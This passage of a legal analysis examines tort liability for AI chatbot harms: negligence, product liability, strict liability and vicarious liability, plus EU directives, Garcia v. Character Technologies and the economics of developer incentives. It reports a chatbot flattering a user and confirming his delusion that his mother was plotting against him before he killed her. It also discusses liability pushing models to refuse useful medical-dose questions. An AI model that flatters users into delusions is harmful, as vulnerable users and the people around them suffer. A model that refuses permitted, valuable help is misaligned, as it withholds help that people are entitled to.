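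Article 3 would have helped claimants prove breach, though only for high-risk systems. A court could have ordered a provider or deployer to disclose evidence, even before the claimant sued, if the claim was plausible and the company had refused a request for the evidence. The court would have had to limit the order to what was necessary and proportionate, and could have taken steps to protect trade secrets. If a defendant disobeyed, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the claimant wanted the evidence to prove. The system's behavior alone could not have triggered this presumption.

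The Commission had considered reversing the burden of proof altogether, but businesses opposed this, so it chose rebuttable presumptions as a more targeted solution. It left the question of strict liability, which the European Parliament had wanted for high-risk systems, to a later review.

Even this compromise failed, and in February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that US Vice President JD Vance had just criticized European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, but that the directive's prospects had already looked poor. The technology industry was pushing for simpler rules, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. The Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, according to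 the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Some lawmakers and national governments resisted, Euronews (2025) reported, but the official notice of withdrawal appeared that October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, argued that the AI Liability Directive would have led to fragmented rules across the EU, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). The directive would have let countries keep rules that were more favorable to claimants. But without it, each country applies its own law on fault, so withdrawing it did not remove the fragmentation. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is now unclear whether claimants can obtain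 the documents that Article 3 would have opened to them. The EU's new product liability directive has its own presumptions, but they do not help a claimant prove carelessness.

### Operational agency

Without a presumption, the claimant has to build a case from whatever technical evidence is available. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose organizing that evidence by what a system's observable traits show about the people who made or used it, without treating the system as a legal person. The goals it pursues, which an expert can study through reward functions and fine-tuning data, are evidence of what those people intended. Its ability to predict outcomes is evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took.

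The proposal draws on a doctrine from corporate criminal law that treats a company as knowing what its employees collectively know. A federal appeals court applied it in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). At an AI company, one engineer might know that users give higher ratings to responses that agree with them, and another might know that some users are delusional, without either seeing the danger.

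For learned behavior, the inference about intent is the weakest. Mukherjee and Chang describe a system's goals as the encoded will of its creators, but training can produce tendencies that nobody chose. OpenAI's reward for thumbs-up ratings is evidence that the company wanted to please users, but hardly that it wanted to confirm their delusions. Mukherjee and Chang accept that a broad goal, such as maximizing engagement at all costs, may be evidence of negligence or recklessness rather than specific intent.

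The inference about foresight is strong when a system has recorded a specific warning, such as the 377 messages that OpenAI's moderation system allegedly flagged in Adam Raine's conversations. But Mukherjee and Chang also suggest that a developer who trains a model on data reflecting a known risk cannot claim ignorance of that risk. Developers train their models on much of the internet, where people have described almost every known danger. This reasoning would therefore make nearly any harm foreseeable, even though no employee has read more than a tiny fraction of the training text.

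The inference about care resembles ordinary negligence law and uses the formula from *Carroll Towing*. A claimant might show that users could easily get around a model's safeguards and that the developer could have afforded better ones.

Mukherjee and Chang leave the burden of proof, factual causation and damages to existing law. Their method would therefore be most useful to a claimant who has obtained the reward definitions and risk scores in discovery and needs to explain to a jury why they matter. A claimant who has only a transcript of the harmful conversation would gain much more from the malfunction doctrine.

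## What a claimant must prove under strict liability

A claimant who cannot prove carelessness, or persuade a jury to infer it, may still win under strict liability. Three forms could apply to AI models. In product liability, the claimant must prove that the model was defective. Under the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, the claimant must prove that the developer was doing something unusually risky. Vicarious liability would treat the model like an employee and make the company pay for the model's wrongs. The families suing OpenAI rely mainly on product liability, because the other two forms would require courts or legislatures to extend existing law.

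### Two tests for a defective design

American courts recognize defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. A model's flaw is usually in every copy, so a claim over a harmful learned behavior normally alleges a defect in design or warnings, not manufacturing.

In California, a claimant can prove a defective design in either of two ways. One is the consumer expectations test, in which jurors decide whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way. The claimant does not have to show what the company knew or what it should have done differently. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited this test to questions that jurors can answer from everyday experience.

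The Adams heirs could argue that nobody needs an expert to know that a chatbot should not confirm a man's belief that his mother is plotting against him. OpenAI could reply that ordinary people have no settled expectations about how a language model behaves after months of conversation. Another difficulty for the heirs is that Suzanne Adams was not the consumer. California has let injured bystanders bring strict liability claims since 1969, but Ramakrishnan warns that courts may still judge safety from the customer's point of view. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), people injured by a fertilizer bomb sued a fertilizer maker. A federal appeals court rejected their claim because they could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. Similarly, a chatbot that flatters its user may meet his expectations even though it endangers his mother.

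The other test, called risk-utility, compares the benefits of a design with its risks. Under California's standard instruction, the claimant must prove that the defendant made or distributed the product, that the claimant suffered harm, and that the design was a substantial factor in causing it. The claimant then wins unless the defendant proves that the benefits outweigh the risks. Jurors consider how severe and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been.

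These considerations are nearly the same as those in the *Carroll Towing* formula for negligence. In the earlier example, the model's expected harm was $60 million, and the developer could prevent it only by withholding the model. The developer wins under both rules if the release was worth $500 million and loses under both if it was worth $40 million.

The risk-utility test is still easier for a California claimant than negligence, because the developer has the burden of persuasion. If the evidence about risks and benefits is evenly balanced, the developer loses. Many other states put this burden on the claimant, who usually has to identify a reasonable alternative design.

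California also lets claimants use a wider range of evidence. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the usual ban on using later safety improvements to prove negligence does not apply to strict product liability. Adams's heirs could therefore use safeguards that OpenAI added after her death as evidence of a defect. The case brought by Soelberg's estate is in federal court, where Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars such evidence in both negligence and strict liability claims.

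Claims about missing warnings depend more openly on fault. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is strictly liable for a missing warning only if the risk was known or knowable at the time. The families would then need much the same test results and internal messages as in a negligence claim.

### Learned behavior as a design

Ramakrishnan doubts that "design" is the right word for much of what a model does. A system prompt that tells a model to please its users is plausibly part of the design, but the weights are found through trial and error during training. If the developer's real mistake was failing to test for sycophancy, telling the jury to consider "an alternative design" may confuse it. Catherine Sharkey, a leading supporter of product liability for AI, replies that a claimant can use a developer's choices about training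 data and testing to argue that the product was defective.

Sharkey's answer works best when the developer already had a safer version. OpenAI could have kept the previous version of GPT-4o instead of releasing its sycophantic update in April 2025, so a claimant harmed by that update could point to a feasible, safer alternative. If every available version had the same flaw, an expert might have to train a new model to prove that a safer one was possible, and that could be too expensive.

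Some failures are not defects in the model. If employees ignored a filter's warnings about a suicidal user, the claimant's complaint is about the employees' conduct. Product liability also requires a sale or other distribution, so it would not cover a developer that let a thief steal its weights. It probably would not cover a developer that published its weights without a commercial motive either.

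A claimant who pleads both strict liability and negligence may lose both if the jury finds no design defect. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that a jury could not find a car's design free of defects and also find that the company had designed it negligently. A claimant who blames poor testing or monitoring should therefore explain to the jury why that conduct was careless even if the design was acceptable.

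### *Garcia* and the product question

A court has to accept that the software is a product before any of these tests apply. Judge Carolyn Kuhl treated social media platforms as services in the litigation that included K.G.M.'s case, while the Missouri Court of Appeals held in *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025) that a ride-sharing app is a product. The leading decision on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida.

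Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months and grew withdrawn. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, because nobody had yet presented evidence at trial.

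Conway observed that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. Garcia complained about what the characters said, including sexual messages and remarks about suicide, but also that the app did not check ages, lacked a way to report problems, gave the characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app and not from "ideas or expressions within the app". She added that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

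This distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check but hard to apply to learned behavior, which a chatbot's users encounter mostly as words. The Adams heirs could argue that sycophancy is a design flaw because it affects conversations on every subject. OpenAI could argue that Soelberg reacted to particular false ideas about his mother. Conway's reasoning supports the heirs, but it may be too broad. Every chatbot reply depends on design choices, and if pointing this out were enough to avoid the exception for ideas, the exception would bar very few claims.

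The company also argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred the claims. Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words produced by a language model express anything. She left the question open for later in the case.

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. In Florida, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. The maker is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into a product, the integration made the product defective, and the defect caused the harm. Conway said Google would not be liable merely because Character Technologies had used technology similar to what Google had published. But Garcia alleged that the founders had initially built the underlying model while working at Google, that Google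 had contributed intellectual property, and that the app could not have run without Google's specialized computing services. If true, these allegations were enough to make Google liable as a component manufacturer.

Conway also let Garcia claim that Google had aided and abetted the company's wrongdoing. This claim requires actual knowledge, so it is harder to prove than negligence. Garcia relied on Google's internal research into the dangers of LaMDA, an earlier chatbot model that the founders had worked on and Google had refused to release in 2021. An ordinary cloud provider that knew nothing about a customer's model would have a much better defense.

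Character Technologies and Google settled the case on confidential terms, as part of their January 2026 agreement with several families. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. A legal practice guide, Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), treats the decision as confirmation that courts are extending their analysis of software design to AI, but one trial judge's early ruling is weak evidence for that conclusion. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, wrote that such early victories might give claimants "false hope".

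A federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. Developers could be liable for defective designs, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products, and could not waive their liability by contract. Deployers could be liable if they substantially modified or deliberately misused a system. Some claims would still depend on fault, because the bill's design and warning provisions refer to reasonable care. Congress has not enacted the bill, and it will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, though a senator could reintroduce it.

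### The EU's product liability directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product, and its recitals, which explain the binding articles, extend this to AI systems that people use through the cloud. A correction in May 2026 clarified that the directive applies to products that companies place on the market from December 9, 2026. Unless someone substantially modifies them, older products remain under a 1985 directive that did not mention software.

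Member states must write the new rules into national law by the same date. A claimant generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as they can, but they may not be able to make it fit fully.

Suppose a new chatbot confirms a man's delusions for months, and in 2027 he kills his mother in an EU country that has adopted the directive. Her family would have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm, but not purely financial loss, so it would not help someone whose AI agent agreed to a bad deal.

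Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider what the public at large can expect, not just the user, so the mother's family would avoid the problem in *Gaines-Tabb*. A general warning that the chatbot makes mistakes would not be a complete defense because, according to the recitals, a company cannot make a defective product safe simply by listing its possible side effects.

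Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. In the recitals, the European Union adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm it causes. This passage fits a system that changes as people use it. Most chatbots change with use only by remembering what a user has told them. If the chatbot had learned to flatter people before its release, the family would rely instead on the general test of defectiveness.

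The developer's best argument may be that the harm came from information, which the recitals exclude from the definition of a product. In *VI v. Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and was hurt, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot seems different, because the software itself generates advice in response to a user, and the new directive expressly covers AI systems. But a court could decide that one false answer is information and that only a broader tendency to give false answers is a defect.

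Under Article 9, once the family has shown that its claim is plausible, a court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The developer may have to compile new documents from its records, and the court can require it to present technical material in an understandable form. This rule is not limited to high-risk systems, unlike the disclosure rule in the withdrawn AI Liability Directive.

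Under Article 10, courts must sometimes presume what a claimant would otherwise have to prove:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company did not disclose the evidence it had to disclose | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
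| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction, and a court might or might not see a chatbot's support for a delusion as equally obvious. The last presumption is more promising for the family. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of complexity and say that a claimant need not explain an AI system's characteristics to show that proof is too difficult. The family would still need evidence that a defect was likely, perhaps from replaying the conversation many times.

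The presumptions may help less with the killing. A court could easily accept that flattery typically reinforces a delusion, but less easily that it typically leads to homicide. But if the family proves causation, the son's share of the blame does not reduce the developer's liability, because Article 13 allows a reduction only for the fault of the injured person or of someone for whom that person is responsible.

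Under Article 11, a developer can still use unpredictability as a defense if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the company knew. In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the Court of Justice held that the same defense in the old directive did not depend on the industry's usual practices. Developers therefore could not rely on the defense merely because none of them tested for sycophancy.

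The developer must prove that the defect was undiscoverable. If simulated conversations with delusional users would have revealed the behavior, the defense should fail even if no scientist could explain how training produced it. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations is arguably discoverable too, because a company could run several million tests. In a negligence case, however, a jury might excuse the company for not running that many.

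For a hosted chatbot, the relevant period can continue after release, because the developer keeps control of the product. A developer that could not have known of a danger on the release date may lose the defense if researchers later publish a way to find it. Article 18 also lets countries keep existing laws that deny this defense, or pass new ones for particular categories of products if they can justify them. Finland and Luxembourg did not allow the defense under the old directive.

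### Abnormally dangerous activities

Weil, who would apply the strict rule for blasting to advanced AI, also compares AI development to keeping a pet tiger. Under the Second Restatement of Torts, courts consider six factors when they decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous:

1. whether it creates a high risk of harm;
2. whether the harm is likely to be great;
3. whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
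4. how common the activity is;
5. whether the place is inappropriate for it;
6. whether its danger outweighs its value to the community.

The Third Restatement reduces these to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The claimant must prove the nature of the activity, causation and damage, but not a defect. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues that advanced AI, like dynamite, meets the first requirement.

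Reasonableness still plays some part under strict liability. To find that care is not enough, a judge has to decide what careful developers could have prevented. Under the sixth factor, the judge also weighs danger against value, as in negligence law, but for the activity as a whole rather than for one company's precaution.

According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil's full proposal would also make developers carry liability insurance that increased with the dangerous capabilities of their models, and courts would award punitive damages to account for uninsurable risks. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, describes the aim as letting people sue over disasters that were "nearly catastrophic".

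A simplified example shows how the punitive damages could work. Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, which would bankrupt the developer before it could pay. The expected loss is $100 million. The model also has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the same danger. To charge the developer for the larger risk, a court would have to add this amount to the compensation for the smaller accident:

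$100 million / 0.01 = $10 billion

This would depart greatly from existing law. Punitive damages normally require malice, recklessness or something similar, so they would bring fault back into a strict liability claim unless courts dropped that requirement. The amount would also be hard to defend. If the victims of the smaller accident received $50 million in compensation, the punitive award would be 200 times as large. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional.

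One of Ramakrishnan's objections to treating AI development as abnormally dangerous is that courts have usually applied the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), an Oregon court refused to apply it to a gun maker because the danger came from misuse of the guns. This objection is weaker for a hosted chatbot, since the developer runs the model itself and the user may not be misusing it.

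The requirement that the activity not be in common usage is a bigger obstacle, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. Under the comments to the Third Restatement, an activity can be common even if few companies carry it out, as with the transmission of electricity. This weakens a reply Weil could make, that only a few companies train the most powerful models, just as only a few do blasting. Ramakrishnan also expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many more developers, which would weaken the argument for strict liability over time.

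A narrower rule could cover only abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. A court would then have to decide which capabilities qualify. Ramakrishnan compares three models: one that can attack critical infrastructure autonomously, one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, and one that finds flaws in simple code. They differ mostly in how much risk they create, which courts already consider in negligence cases. Legislators could still define which capabilities qualify, perhaps by listing them, but they would have to revise the list often.

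The narrower rule would also exclude the Adams case. Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. Someone who trips over a crate of dynamite cannot rely on the strict liability rule for blasting. If a model is abnormally dangerous because it could help somebody start a pandemic, that does not make its developer strictly liable when the model encourages a delusion.

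Other scholars would choose a liability rule for each use of AI. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation, depending on the setting and the type of harm. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would base the decision on what risk remains after reasonable care, who can reduce it and who can insure it. Logue rejects liability without fault for AI financial advisers, because a market crash hurts all their clients at once and the advisers cannot control it. Chatbots that encourage delusions are harder to classify. The resulting deaths happen separately, so an insurer can spread the cost, but one bad update can reach every user on the same day.

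### Treating the model as an employee

An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. Several scholars would extend this rule to AI. The claimant would have to prove that the model did something that would have been a tort if a person had done it, and that it did so while doing its job. The claimant would not have to investigate how the company trained or tested the model.

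The approach works best for behavior that resembles an intentional tort. If an AI sales agent lies to a customer to get her money, a court can recognize fraud without deciding whether the agent is conscious. The customer could then recover her loss even if it was purely financial.

Negligence is much harder to judge in a model, because a model may produce a diagnosis without any deliberation that a court could examine. Some scholars would compare error rates instead. Suppose careful doctors miss 5% of tumors in a certain kind of scan and a model misses 3%. Under this test, the model would never be negligent, even when it missed a large tumor that any doctor would have seen.

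The baseline also becomes circular as professionals adopt AI. If nearly all doctors use the same model, their error rate is the model's error rate. Some tasks have no human baseline. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an assistant that runs a whole house and accidentally burns it down. A court could compare it with other AI systems, but would have to decide whether to include systems that have different designs, use less computing power or do other kinds of work.

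In the Adams case, the choice of comparison could decide the outcome. A therapist who told Soelberg that his mother was plotting to kill him would almost certainly be negligent, while a friend who foolishly agreed with him might owe no legal duty. ChatGPT resembled each in some ways, and the heirs and OpenAI would choose different comparisons.

Judging the model separately can also produce arbitrary results. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. If the model invented the answer, a court might call it negligent. If it copied the answer from a database that its developer had carelessly filled, it may have behaved reasonably. The user is equally sick in both cases, and only an ordinary negligence claim addresses the developer's carelessness.

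The scope of employment creates further gaps. An agent asked to buy party supplies is probably acting outside the scope of its job if it defrauds a stranger on an unrelated matter. A model that a member of the public has downloaded and runs at home is no longer working for its developer.

### One death under four rules

The table shows what the Adams heirs would have to prove under each rule, assuming that a California court was willing to apply it.

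| | Negligence | Product liability for design | Abnormally dangerous activity | Vicarious liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct or product | OpenAI took less than reasonable care | ChatGPT was a product and failed either design test | Providing ChatGPT was abnormally dangerous | A person who gave the same replies on the job would have committed a tort |
| Proof of OpenAI's carelessness | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
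| Causation | Carelessness led to the replies, which led Soelberg to kill | The defective design led to the replies, which led him to kill | The activity's special danger led him to kill | The wrongful replies led him to kill |
| Damage | Adams's death | Adams's death | Adams's death | Adams's death |

Under the risk-utility test, OpenAI would have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks, and the heirs would have to prove everything else in that column.

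Strict liability makes the first part of causation easier to prove, because the heirs would not have to connect the replies to a particular careless act, such as omitting a test. Weil considers this requirement of negligence law a serious obstacle because models are so opaque. Under the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, they would instead have to show that the activity's special danger caused the death, whatever tests the company had run.

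Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax this requirement when they have strong evidence of carelessness. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after doctors prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. Her husband could not prove directly that the excess dose, rather than the drug itself, had caused the disease. The appeals court upheld the award, reasoning that an overdose is wrongful because it increases the risk of such reactions. If OpenAI carelessly omitted a test for sycophancy and its model then encouraged a delusion, the heirs could make a similar argument. But they would first have to prove the carelessness, which strict liability would not require.

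No rule in the table removes the second part. OpenAI could have released a defective chatbot, or carried on an abnormally dangerous activity, and still not be liable if Soelberg would have killed his mother anyway.

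## How each rule affects caution, testing and disclosure

The rules that decide whether the Adams heirs recover anything also affect what developers do before anyone is hurt. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, but it may also have reasons to remove a useful feature, skip a test that could reveal a problem, or discourage engineers from writing down their worries. Most claims about these effects come from economic models, and there is very little data on AI developers.

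### How carefully, and how much

Shavell's *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980) compares the two rules by the incentives they give people to reduce accidents. Economists who follow this approach distinguish how carefully someone does an activity (the level of care) from how much of it they do (the level of activity).

Suppose a delivery company can check a truck's brakes before each trip. The check costs $3 and cuts the expected cost of accidents from $20 a trip to $10. Under negligence, the company makes the check because skipping it would be careless. It then owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it makes any trip that earns more than $3. Under strict liability, it makes the same check but also pays for the remaining accidents, so it makes only trips that earn more than $13. A trip that earns $8 goes ahead under negligence, even though it costs the company and its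 victims a total of $13. Economists therefore say that strict liability controls both how careful a company is and how much of the activity it does.

In this model, strict liability also encourages precautions that a court cannot evaluate. *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (Jacob and Shapira, 2022), summarizing Shavell's work, explains that a company may neglect such precautions under negligence because a court can penalize only the carelessness it can detect. For an AI developer, one such precaution might be having staff read the transcripts of test conversations attentively. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the resulting harm whether or not anyone can tell how attentive the staff were.

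In an interview with AXRP, Weil applied similar economics to AI. Training and deploying advanced models creates externalities, meaning harm to people outside any transaction with the developer. If the developer pays only when it is careless, it can ignore the remaining risk when deciding how many models to release and how widely.

Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the release itself as careless. This works for a large decision with a large risk, but less well for gradual growth. Suppose a companion chatbot seriously harms one user in a million despite reasonable care. A court probably wouldn't find the developer careless for advertising it to another million people, even though one more person would probably be seriously harmed. Strict liability would make the developer count that injury as a cost of the advertising.

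The model assumes, however, that the developer collects the benefits of its activity, can pay for the harm, and cannot escape liability through a lack of evidence. All three assumptions may be false for an AI developer.

### Benefits the developer does not collect

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask want to avoid hurting themselves, but a few may use the answer to take an overdose. Suppose frank answers are worth $50 million a year to the public, the developer collects $5 million of that, and misuse causes $20 million in harm. The answers do $30 million more good than harm. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm and loses $15 million, so it makes the model refuse. Under negligence, a court should find the answers reasonable, so the developer can keep providing them.

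The same reasoning could affect which customers a developer serves. Ramakrishnan suggests that a company might sell to businesses instead of the public just because some members of the public have mental health problems that increase its liability. A negligence rule reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it, since juries make mistakes and even a careful defendant has to pay lawyers.

Supporters of strict liability can answer that the government should subsidize activities that benefit people who do not pay for them, as both Shavell and Weil have argued. But a general subsidy would not change a developer's decision about whether its model should discuss doses of medicine. A developer that received $100 million for research would still be $15 million better off if its model refused. The government would have to pay at least $15 million specifically for those answers, and then work out a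 similar payment for every other useful but risky thing the model does. Ramakrishnan reasonably doubts that any legislature will do this. Courts may be better placed to weigh such benefits case by case, and *The Domain of Torts* argues that they already do when an activity serves the public.

An English judge wrote in *Powell v. Fall* (1880) that a business that cannot pay for the damage it causes ought to close. Ramakrishnan responds that liability has probably driven useful vaccines off the market, and cites research finding that vaccine development flourished after Congress shielded manufacturers. This historical evidence is only partly comparable to AI, because a vaccine protects even people who never take it, and Congress also set up a fund to compensate people injured by vaccines.

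The objection is weakest when the behavior has no value to anyone. The public loses nothing if ChatGPT stops telling disturbed men that their mothers are plotting against them. Ramakrishnan accepts that strict liability limited to such malfunctions would mostly avoid the problem. But a developer worried about liability might still stop its chatbot from discussing dangerous relatives, even with people whose relatives really are dangerous.

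### When the developer cannot pay

Ramakrishnan also imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a powerful model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Suppose the developer is worth $900 billion and the riskier release would earn it an extra $2 billion.

The expected harm is $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the riskier one. Under strict liability, though, either disaster costs the developer everything it has and no more:

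1% × $900 billion = $9 billion

The developer's own expected loss is the same with either release, so it chooses the riskier one. That choice gains the developer $2 billion and adds $40 billion to the expected harm.

Under negligence, the developer keeps its assets if a jury decides that it took reasonable care. Suppose a jury would certainly find the riskier release negligent but has a 30% chance of finding that the safer one met the standard of reasonable care. The developer's expected loss from the safer release then falls by $2.7 billion, to $6.3 billion. That reduction is more than the extra profit from the riskier release, so the developer chooses the safer one. If the chance were only 20%, the reduction would be $1.8 billion and the developer would choose the riskier release.

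The argument therefore depends on whether jurors would ever excuse a developer after a trillion-dollar disaster. Ramakrishnan thinks even a modest chance of being excused would matter, given the sums involved. That chance would also give the company's lawyers an argument for caution that they would not have under strict liability.

Another of Ramakrishnan's examples shows a limit to what negligence can do. A developer worth $5 billion could cause a $200 billion disaster. Without any safety program the risk is 2%, and the developer can choose among three programs:

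| Safety program | Cost of program | Risk of disaster | Developer's expected total under strict liability | Expected total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Both totals include the cost of the program. The developer's total includes only the $5 billion it could lose, while the last column includes the full $200 billion. The comprehensive program is best for everyone together, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one.

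Ramakrishnan says that negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the two better programs, but on these figures the incentive is strong enough only for the advanced program. If a jury would accept that program as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is cheaper than the basic program's $60 million. If the jury would accept only the comprehensive program, avoiding liability would cost $200 million, so the developer would do better to buy the basic program and risk bankruptcy. A very demanding standard of care can therefore make a company less careful when it cannot pay for the harm it might cause.

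Compulsory insurance could correct this. If the law made the developer insure against the full $200 billion, at a premium equal to the expected loss, the developer would face the totals in the last column and choose the comprehensive program, even under strict liability. Insurance for a smaller amount would still help. With $20 billion of cover on top of its own $5 billion, the advanced program would be cheapest for the developer, at $175 million.

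The insurer would have to check which program the developer used, because a premium that didn't depend on safety would give the developer no reason to improve it. The insurer would also have to price a kind of disaster that has never happened. Insurance would do little in the trillion-dollar example. No insurer could pay $5 trillion, and a policy capped at $1 trillion would cost about $10 billion for either release, because both have a 1% chance of using up the whole policy. Capped insurance can give a developer a reason to make a disaster less likely, but not to limit the damage beyond the cap.

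A company that has already caused a disaster large enough to bankrupt it may become more reckless. Ramakrishnan worries that, while it waits for the trial, it will race to build a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to pay the damages. If that fails, the company goes bankrupt, as it would have anyway. Like the rest of the insolvency argument, this prediction assumes that the company acts purely on calculated self-interest, and no AI developer has yet faced claims large enough to test it.

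### Why a developer might prefer not to know

A bad test result can lead to punitive damages because it can prove that a developer knew of a danger, and this gives developers a reason to avoid testing. Ramakrishnan notes that makers of toxic chemicals and other dangerous products have had similar reasons, but that regulators can require tests of chemicals and cars. AI developers face no comparable regulation.

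Negligence law already discourages developers from skipping routine tests. The tests they are most likely to skip are the ones nobody expects them to run. Suppose a developer could spend $1 million to study whether its chatbot harms people in a way that no one has considered. There is a 10% chance that it does, in which case a $50 million fix would prevent $200 million in injuries. On average, running the study and making the fix if necessary would cost $6 million and prevent $20 million in injuries.

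Under negligence, a developer that skips the study owes nothing if no reasonable developer would have thought of it. Strict liability has a real advantage here, because skipping the study costs the developer an average of $20 million in compensation, which makes the study well worth its price.

Ramakrishnan considers strict liability only a partial solution, because juries can still award punitive damages against a strictly liable company that knew of a danger, and they tend to award more for pain and suffering when they are angry. Legislators could abolish those awards, but having to pay compensation alone often gives companies too little reason to be careful.

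Under strict liability, a company also gains more when nobody can prove causation. Suppose that without the study, only one victim in five could prove that the chatbot caused the injury. Skipping the study would then cost $4 million instead of $20 million, so the $6 million study would no longer be worth running. A developer might even publish a model's weights partly because it would then have no logs connecting the model to a cyberattack. If the developer had no good reason to publish, a jury could hold that choice against it under negligence, but not under strict liability.

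Companies may do too little safety research even if they never think about lawsuits. Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, points out that an individual firm may not have enough reason to find out whether a new precaution is worth its cost, because its competitors can use the answer without paying for the research.

Nobody has measured how much liability discourages AI developers from testing, but the California cases give company lawyers reason to worry. OpenAI published a candid account of its sycophantic update and later published GPT-4o's scores on self-harm tests, and the Raine family's lawyers have used both against the company.

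### What lawsuits bring to light

Lawsuits can also uncover what companies would not reveal voluntarily. Jacob and Shapira argue that negligence suits do this better than strict liability suits, because lawyers who must prove carelessness investigate what the company knew, what it could have done and how it compared with its competitors. Customers can use these findings to avoid careless companies, which would then do less business. If so, a negligence rule also reduces dangerous activity, through an effect that Shavell's model leaves out.

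Jacob and Shapira's best evidence comes from medicine. Doctors' organizations in several countries have lobbied to replace negligence with strict liability for malpractice, even though patients would then win more easily. Jacob and Shapira explain that insurers pay the damages but cannot restore a doctor's reputation. They also cite a study of American obstetricians, in which those found negligent in court ended up with fewer private patients and more patients whose care was government-funded.

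In an example from the car industry, General Motors expected to recall 800,000 cars over a faulty ignition switch and eventually recalled 2.6 million, according to Fortune's *Auto recalls rising* (2015). Its engineers and managers had known of the defect for at least a decade. Regulators had access to the data but had failed to analyze it. Jacob and Shapira credit lawsuits by victims' families with making the problem clear enough for regulators to act.

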